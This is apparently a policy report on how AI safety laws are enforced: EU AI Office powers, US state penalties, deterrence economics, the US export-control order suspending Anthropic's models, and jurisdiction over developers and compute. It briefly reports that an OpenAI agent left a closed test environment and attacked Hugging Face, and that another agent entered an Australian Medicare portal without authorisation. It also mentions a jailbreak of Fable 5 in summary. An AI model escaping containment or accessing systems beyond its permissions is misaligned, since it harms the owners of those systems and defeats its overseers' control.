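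About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 others received questions on copyright and training data, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

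The requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not open one. The Commission has meanwhile prepared for the second step, evaluation. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission said it was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

The testing will require staff. The AI Office had 145 in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, put the number working on enforcement at about 35. That is three or four people for each company that received the safety questions, even if they did nothing else. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

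Outside estimates of the staff the office needs are much higher. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the number at over 150 and attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the office still has to choose them and judge their work.

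### Penalties in California, New York and Illinois

American states have much smaller fines and a different procedure. The Commission imposes a fine itself, and the company must go to court to fight it. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and must sue to get them. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services and breaking the developer's own safety framework.

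New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on the attorney general for enforcement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower figures before signing it. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Unlike an emergency agency, that regulator has long experience of supervising rich companies.

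Illinois's SB 315 differs most from the California and New York laws in how the state would learn of a breach. It requires developers to use outside evaluators, who may notice a broken promise that the developer would never have reported. Legislators dropped this requirement from both the California and New York bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. California relies more on employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report serious dangers. CSIS found no such protection in New York's RAISE Act.

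California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.0025 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion, and a thousandth of the law's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. Some penalties under SB 1047, an earlier California bill, could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, or $100 million if that compute cost $1 billion. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

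### When a fine deters

A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if the expected fine is larger than the gain from the breach. The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning standard in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let p be the chance that the enforcer detects and proves the breach, c the chance that it collects the money, F the fine, and G the gain. The condition is

p × c × F > G.

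The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so doubling that chance raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine. A high maximum fine may therefore deter little if the regulator has too few staff to detect violations.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could earn an extra €400 million by skipping a month of safety evaluation that the AI Act requires. The Commission has a 40 per cent chance of detecting this and a 90 per cent chance of then collecting the fine. At the ceiling of €1.2 billion, the expected fine is 0.4 × 0.9 × €1.2 billion, or €432 million, which is just enough to deter the developer. If the Commission imposes only half the maximum, the expected fine falls to €216 million and the developer skips the evaluation. If the evaluation takes two months and the gain doubles, even the maximum fine is too low.

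A small developer faces a larger expected fine relative to its turnover. If its turnover were €300 million, an equivalent gain of 1 per cent would be €3 million, against an expected fine of up to €5.4 million.

Suppose that the large developer is in San Francisco, its published framework promises the same month of evaluation, and it would gain $400 million by breaking the promise. California's chance of detecting the breach is again 40 per cent, but collection is certain because the company has property in the state. The expected penalty for one violation is 0.4 × 1 × $1 million, or $400,000. California would have to prove a thousand separate violations for the expected penalty to equal the gain. SB 53 does not specify whether each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. If each day did count, a 30-day breach would bring the expected penalty to $12 million, or 3 per cent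 of the gain.

The Californian law still has some value, because a proven violation would embarrass the company and help anyone who later sued it for negligence. That harm could be much greater than the penalty. Most developers also have reasons other than fines to test their models. But the penalty alone would not stop a developer that had decided breaking the law was worth it.

The condition also leaves out the enforcer's willingness to impose a fine. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its digital competition rules, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reported. The Commission might detect a breach by an American developer and be very likely to collect a fine, yet decide against imposing one because a trade dispute would do Europe too much harm. The developer then faces a lower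 p than the quality of the Commission's tests would suggest.

### Prosecuting individuals

One answer to weak fines is to punish the people who make the decisions. A fine falls mainly on shareholders, while the manager who ordered the release may already have collected a bonus and left. A prison sentence would punish that manager directly, since the company can't serve it instead.

Neither Article 101 nor the penalty provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide for imprisonment. Prosecutors have to use general criminal law, for example against executives who lie to investors or federal officials. (They also use export-control law against people who smuggle AI chips.)

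The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows what fines and criminal penalties can achieve. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties for cheating on emissions tests. That January, the FBI arrested Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with American regulators, in Miami at the end of a holiday. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years in prison. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but could not bring him to trial because he stayed in Germany, whose constitution bars the extradition of Germans to the United States.

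Criminal penalties also have drawbacks for safety. If engineers fear prison after an accident, they may stop writing down their doubts, and the incident reports that SB 53 depends on would become less candid. Prosecutors also have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard when hundreds of people worked on a model and none of them foresaw what it would do. A government that wanted to punish a company for its politics could do far more damage with criminal charges than the Pentagon did with a procurement label.

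A narrow offence avoids much of this. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets prosecutors charge a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to make the company answer the regulator's information requests. A similar offence for AI would punish executives who hid test results, but not those who honestly misjudged a risk. It would also raise the chance of detecting violations, which fines need in order to deter.

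### Orders to stop

Fines are even less adequate when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing €500 billion in damage and will earn the developer €2 billion. The expected damage is €5 billion, so the developer should not go ahead. But even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of €1.2 billion, it would still gain €800 million. If the disaster happened, a fine would not undo the deaths, and the company might not survive to pay it. An effective order prevents the release regardless of how much the developer would have gained.

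This is a good argument for putting orders first when the danger is catastrophic, but it depends on the orders working. If a provider ignores a request to withdraw its model from the EU market, the Commission's sanction under the AI Act is a fine with the same 3 per cent ceiling. A developer that was willing to pay a fine for the original breach may also be willing to pay one for ignoring the request. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as the company disobeys, but sets no rate for them. An American judge can go further and raise the fines for contempt until the company complies, or jail the executives responsible.

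An order to take a model off the European market can also miss the danger, because it does nothing about copies that the developer runs in its own laboratory. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July left a closed test environment on its own initiative, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The Commission would have to demand safeguards inside the company for such copies, after an evaluation. If the developer has published the weights, a recall comes too late, because anyone may have downloaded them.

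American states have mostly avoided the subject. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York include this requirement. A state attorney general might persuade a court to issue an injunction under general consumer or public-nuisance law, but would first have to learn about the danger. The Commission has five years to fine a company for an infringement, and each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts that period, usually up to a limit of ten years. But an order to stop a dangerous release has to come before the release, so early access to information matters more than the size of any penalty.

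Speed increases the risk of error. If a court annuls a fine, the Commission can return the money with interest, but it can't undo a six-month block on a model during which competitors overtook the developer. Officials who can block a model on a first impression could also use that power to protect a domestic rival or punish a critic. A legislature could limit the damage by letting an emergency order lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Most developers could survive a wrongful delay of that length, and evaluators with full access to the model could run many tests in that time.

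## Jurisdiction over developers

The fastest order to stop a frontier model so far came from the developer's home country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours no customer in any country could use them. A country where Anthropic only sold the models could have fined the company or closed its own market, but it could not have ended access in other countries.

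### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a limited group (National Law Review). The government suspended access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

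Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" notice under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. In these notices, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such notices to restrict chip sales to China but, as far as anyone knows, never to control a particular frontier model.

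*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines the two provisions Commerce cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits the order poorly, because the order covered a Canadian nurse as much as a Chinese intelligence officer and the letter named no military-intelligence use. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a frontier model better but leaves open whether using one is an export.

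### Whether using a model is an export

Sending the model's weights to another country would be an export in the ordinary sense. Inside the United States, the Commerce Department relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents, but it could cover an engineer on a temporary visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

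Weights suit this rule well because they are the technology itself, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Ordinary customers never receive the weights; they send a prompt over the internet and get an answer. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of software that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use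 controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as technology. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, called the legal authority plausible. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, was more sceptical. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers doubted the existing law covered it. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to settle the question.

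### How the order took effect worldwide

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A company in France lost access although no American official had acted in France. The order stayed within the Lotus judgment's limit on acting in another state's territory because the United States compelled a company at home, and that company changed its own service abroad.

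The penalties help explain why Anthropic complied so quickly. A wilful violation of the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order about the same model, which makes the episode close to an experiment on the effect of compulsion.

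Like a recall, the order would have come too late if Anthropic had already published the weights.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. His view of the motive is persuasive, since American customers lost the models too. But whatever Washington intended, a European hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would still have lost the service, and its own government could not have ordered Anthropic to restore it in breach of American law.

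### Power without reasons

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them too. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak.

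Sacks described a much graver problem, saying that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Outsiders could not judge between the two accounts because the government did not publish its evidence, nor could they tell why it had singled out Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the order was connected to the Pentagon's dispute with the company, and suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

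The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, partly explained the order to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, had not reviewed this decision, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

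Judges have limited power to correct this. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary review that lets American courts overturn arbitrary agency action. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it can't use the most common ground for making an agency defend its reasoning. In the Pentagon case, by contrast, a judge read the government's file and found that an official had written the rationale after the decision.

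Commerce first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, DW reported. On 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it lifted the controls on both models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement attributed the change to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

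These promises are hard to reconcile with either account of the danger. They seem a weak remedy if the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, unless Anthropic also made technical changes that neither side described. If the jailbreak only found known bugs, the government had little reason to cut off worldwide access to two models.

Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Even a two-week limit on emergency orders would have helped, because Commerce would have had to justify this order to a judge by 26 June.

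The order also gave officials a new threat to use against developers who stay out of a voluntary scheme. Under that scheme, set up by a June executive order, developers may show the government their models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer declined, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

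### Washington and the states

Anthropic has its headquarters in California, but the state had no part in the order because export controls are a federal matter. States have, however, written most of the American safety law that binds frontier developers, and the Trump administration wants to stop them. In December 2025 the president told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous.

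An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised can override one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. California's SB 53 therefore binds developers, and New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027, unless Congress overrides them or a court finds that they conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

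A state's rules can also affect developers based in other states. In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although almost all the pork came from other states. A Texas developer that sells in California could not defeat a California safety rule merely by showing that the rule changed how it operated in Texas. It might have a stronger argument that a duty to publish safety information compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

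### The EU and foreign providers

The European Union, like California with its pork law, regulates producers based elsewhere that sell in its market, though most of the AI developers are overseas. The AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", in the text reproduced by ETO AGORA. An American or Chinese developer that sells in Europe therefore falls under the Act even if it has no office there.

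Article 54 of the Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market, so that the EU has someone to deal with on its own territory (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, provides information to the AI Office and cooperates with it. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office, according to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

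A representative helps most with documents and communication, because it gives the AI Office an address for its requests and keeps some of the evidence within the EU. But the Act imposes fines for general-purpose models on the provider, and a representative may be a small firm that holds none of the provider's money. A developer that ignored the whole Act might also never appoint a representative.

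### Models used only in-house

The market connection is weakest for a model its developer never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, discusses such models because OpenAI found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in July's attack on Hugging Face. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

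On a first reading, the EU AI Act does not cover general-purpose models that have not been placed on the market. It applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when the provider places them on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before that point.

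Pistillo's main argument for the opposite view depends on the difference between a model and a system. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs software around it, access to tools, and permission to use them. Together with the model, these make up an AI system, which a provider can put into service for its own use. Recital 97 of the Act states that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model used this way would therefore fall under the Act even if the developer never offered it to customers.

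The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would say that its research assistant qualifies. The Commission could answer that a model which designs the company's next product is essential to that product. Separate exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release make the outcome even harder to predict. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, accepts that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly covers internal use.

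Territory also limits the Commission's authority. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU. If a developer's staff in Paris use the internal model, the connection to the EU is clear. Another provision covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so sending research results from San Francisco to the Paris office might be enough. A developer could avoid both links by keeping the model and its results in the United States, where the Commission would have little basis for authority and no inspectors.

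### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview AI, a company in New York, copied billions of photographs of people from the internet and built a tool that lets police identify someone from a picture of their face. European data-protection law covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. On that basis, the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored the French authority's earlier order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. No authority is known to have collected any of the €95.7 million total.

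Clearview disputes that European law applies to it, but the regulators decided otherwise and their orders are valid in their own countries. The authorities' main problem is that Clearview has no office in the EU and few assets there to seize. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and American courts still generally refuse to collect foreign fines. They are more willing to enforce foreign judgments that compensate private victims, so a damages award might be easier to enforce in New York than a regulator's fine.

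In Britain, the dispute was about whether the data-protection regulator had authority over Clearview. The regulator fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the following year because Clearview's customers were foreign government bodies, whose work the tribunal considered outside British data-protection law. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. Without legal authority over a company, a regulator cannot lawfully collect a fine from it, even if the company has enough money in Britain to pay.

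Clearview has given up more under American law. In 2022 the company settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave class members in a group of lawsuits a 23 per cent stake in the company. The stake was then worth roughly $50 million.

European authorities may have more success pursuing individuals. The Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in October 2025. A conviction would not bring the managers to Austria, but it could expose them to arrest if they travelled to Europe, much as Volkswagen's Oliver Schmidt was arrested in the United States after a holiday in Miami.

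### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, had a similar experience with 4chan, an American message board. The Act covers foreign websites with a significant number of British users. Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content. 4chan did not reply, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 for each further day without a reply, up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. The company had already sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom could not serve binding demands on an American company by email.

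Ofcom's authority under British law was fairly clear, but its requests and fines needed cooperation from 4chan, which had no assets in Britain to seize. The Act also lets Ofcom ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it. These companies have offices and assets in Britain, so the court can compel them even if 4chan rejects its jurisdiction.

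A market state could block a chatbot's website in the same way, though some users would get around the block with a VPN. Still, most frontier developers are much easier to enforce against than 4chan or Clearview. They have European subsidiaries, staff and large business customers, and would lose far more by ignoring a fine.

### The Medicare portal

Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting images of Australians' faces, and a tribunal agreed in 2023 that the company was subject to Australian law. In 2024 the privacy commissioner decided that pursuing it further was not worth the resources.

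Australia faced a different problem when an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's conduct was connected with Australia through the computer system it entered, not through a sale. Australia's criminal law on unauthorised access to computers covers acts abroad that have their result in Australia, so the country has a strong claim to legal authority.

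Applying that law to an agent is harder. The basic offence requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and an AI agent is not a person prosecutors can charge. They would have to prove that the company was at fault, perhaps under a rule that requires the court to consider whether its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The best evidence would be OpenAI's logs and its engineers' messages, most of which are probably in the United States, so Australian police would have to ask OpenAI for them or go through the American authorities. OpenAI has paying customers in Australia, so collecting a fine could be easier than it would have been from Clearview.

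The Australian AI Safety Institute could help investigators understand what the agent did, but it has no enforcement powers. Australia's formal response to such an incident therefore depends on police and regulators with older mandates, and on how much information OpenAI and the United States choose to share.

### Middle powers that can measure but not compel

Australia is typical in this respect, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). The paper covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, ranging from France, Japan and Britain to Kenya, Peru and Taiwan, and none of them hosts a frontier developer. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but they use fewer than the 10^26 operations that California sets as its threshold.

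Five researchers searched official legal sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and sent their results to outside experts. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and 22 per cent of those provisions were in binding law. They left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret, so the study may understate what these governments could do in an emergency like the one Commerce claimed in June.

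The weakness is clearest in evaluation, where the researchers found 136 provisions on testing AI or verifying claims about it, only six of them in binding law. Two of those six impose a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. By the stricter count in the paper's abstract, there is no binding duty of this kind outside the EU. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow the company to assess itself.

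Schwab and colleagues examined national safety institutes in countries including Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. None of these institutes has enforcement powers. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most capable, but it tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make a developer change a model. Of eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

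This lack of legal authority differs from the one in the British Clearview case. International law would let most of these states regulate models sold on their territory, but their parliaments have not given the institutes that power. Other public bodies may have it. Nearly half of the 144 in the study have some enforcement power, and a bank supervisor that received an alarming test result could order its banks to stop using the model. Japanese guidance can also have more force in practice than in law, because companies that want government contracts tend to follow it. Neither route reaches a developer that keeps a dangerous model in its own laboratory.

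### Whether market access gives leverage

Legislatures could give these institutes more powers, and the usefulness of those powers would depend on how much developers wanted to stay in the market. OpenAI's response to an Italian order suggests that they may want to stay a great deal. In March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT, then restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

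Those changes were cheap. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $800 million in one country before compliance costs. If the country demands local safety documents that cost $10 million a year, the developer will supply them. If it demands changes to the model that would cost the developer $2 billion a year worldwide, leaving is cheaper. If five such countries make the same demand together, leaving all five would cost the developer $4 billion a year, so it has a reason to comply.

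Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether the EU's rules will change what developers do elsewhere. One view is that they will change little, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for Europe. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and since maintaining a separate version for each market would be expensive, the European standard would tend to become the global one. The second view is stronger for safety training and protection of the weights than for incident reports and published summaries, which are easy to confine to one market.

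Companies have also kept products out of a jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text, from the EU because it considered the rules there too unpredictable. Meta lost little by this, since it was giving the models away, but European businesses could not use them.

Governments can retaliate on a developer's behalf. Canada planned to start collecting a digital services tax from large technology companies on 30 June 2025. Three days before that, President Trump broke off trade talks, and on 29 June Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. Canada had clear authority to tax the companies' Canadian revenue, and the companies had plenty of assets there, but it feared for its exports to the United States. Anton Leicht concludes from such pressures that middle powers should focus on how people use AI within their borders and stop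 trying to constrain frontier development.

His argument is strongest for a country acting alone against an American developer that the White House supports. It is weaker when the home state also wants the developer restrained, or when several large markets make the same demand and the US would have to punish all of them. The EU is the most likely place for such a coalition to start because it has the largest market in the study and an office with enforcement powers, but its members would still have to agree in advance to share the cost of American tariffs.

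## Jurisdiction over chips, data centres and cloud services

A country with no frontier developer may still host the machines that developers use. Malaysia is one of the main importers of advanced AI chips, and it can send inspectors into a data centre in Johor without asking any other government. But the customer renting those chips may be in Shanghai, and the company that designed them is in California, so several states can have a claim to jurisdiction over the same machine.

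### Why compute is easier to control than software

A thief can send a model's weights abroad in an afternoon, but moving 100,000 chips takes much longer and is hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators: outsiders can detect it, suppliers and states can withhold it, and its quantity is measurable.

Large sites are the easiest to detect because they use so much power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, and about twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, based on the figure Ansari cites of 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A utility might never notice a load that small, but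 it has to plan years ahead for a 140-megawatt site.

Withholding chips is practical because few companies make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could produce chips below 14 nanometres, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production of the most advanced chips. All three depend on ASML, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns.

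These advantages shrink as the computing spreads across more sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, but if the method works at that scale, a developer could divide a training run among small sites in several states. An electricity meter also can't show whether a site is training a model or simulating the climate. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar data, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

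### The power connection in Texas

A large data centre needs a connection to the grid, which gives local and regional governments leverage over new sites. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals. A company awaiting approval there could own the land, the building and the chips and still be unable to run the chips on grid power. Texas can do this largely without the federal government because most of the state has its own grid, with few links to the rest of the country, and the federal energy regulator has limited authority over it.

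A pause on approvals doesn't affect a data centre that already has its grid connection, and a company that can't get one may build its own gas turbines or move to another state. A 2025 Texas law requires users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after that year to let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. An emergency here means a shortage of electricity, so an official who feared a dangerous training run would need another legal basis for cutting the power.

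### From the factory to the remote user

Nvidia may design an AI chip in California that TSMC makes in Taiwan, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Another manufacturer may then build the chip into a server, which a Malaysian company installs in Johor and rents to a company in Shanghai.

The United States has territorial authority over the chip's designers. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan can inspect TSMC's plant or stop the finished chip at the port. If the manufacturer builds the server in the United States, American customs officers can refuse to let it leave. If the server is going to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia gains authority when it arrives. Malaysia can refuse to admit the server, or later seize it or cut off its power. If a company in Shanghai uses the server remotely, China can forbid the company to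 use foreign chips or demand to know what it trained on them, but China has no officers in Johor who could inspect or seize the server.

American export law claims authority over chips well beyond US territory. It can apply to a chip that has left the United States and to one shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, although authority based on territory alone would cover neither.

### The foreign direct product rule

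The United States' claim to jurisdiction over chips made abroad rests mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make outside the country. The rule can cover goods that American technology helped to make, even if they contain none.

For advanced computing, BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets two conditions. First, the product must be on a list that includes advanced AI chips and the computers built around them, and it must either be a direct product of specified American technology or software or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so most AI chips meet this condition. Second, the product must be going to a covered destination. The November 2024 text covered sales to certain countries, and sales anywhere to companies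 headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed states. BIS has since widened this condition to the whole world, and it kept that scope in a new rule of November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A chip that meets both conditions is subject to American law, but whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the buyer, the destination and the use.

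Other governments have long objected to this kind of claim. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline because they used American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that there was no known rule of international law for claiming authority over people abroad on that basis. The administration withdrew the measure within months. The objection still has force under the "genuine connection" standard, because a Taiwanese company that sells to a Malaysian one may have no tie to the United States except the origin of its tools.

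Companies mostly comply anyway, because they need something the United States controls. When it extended a version of the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American companies and could not run its factories for long without American equipment. In 2023 Seagate, a hard-drive maker run from California, agreed to pay $300 million after BIS accused it of selling Huawei more than seven million drives in violation of the rule.

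BIS could compel Seagate at home, but it has to rely on exclusion against a foreign company with no American assets. It can put the company on the Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to it. This exclusion is much stronger than a trade club's because American suppliers risk prosecution if they break it, but it has little effect on a Chinese factory that can operate without American tools.

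BIS has also made chip manufacturers check their customers. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip makers and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer lacks official approval. TSMC therefore does part of BIS's screening in Taiwan, where BIS has no authority to send its own inspectors.

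### Smuggled servers

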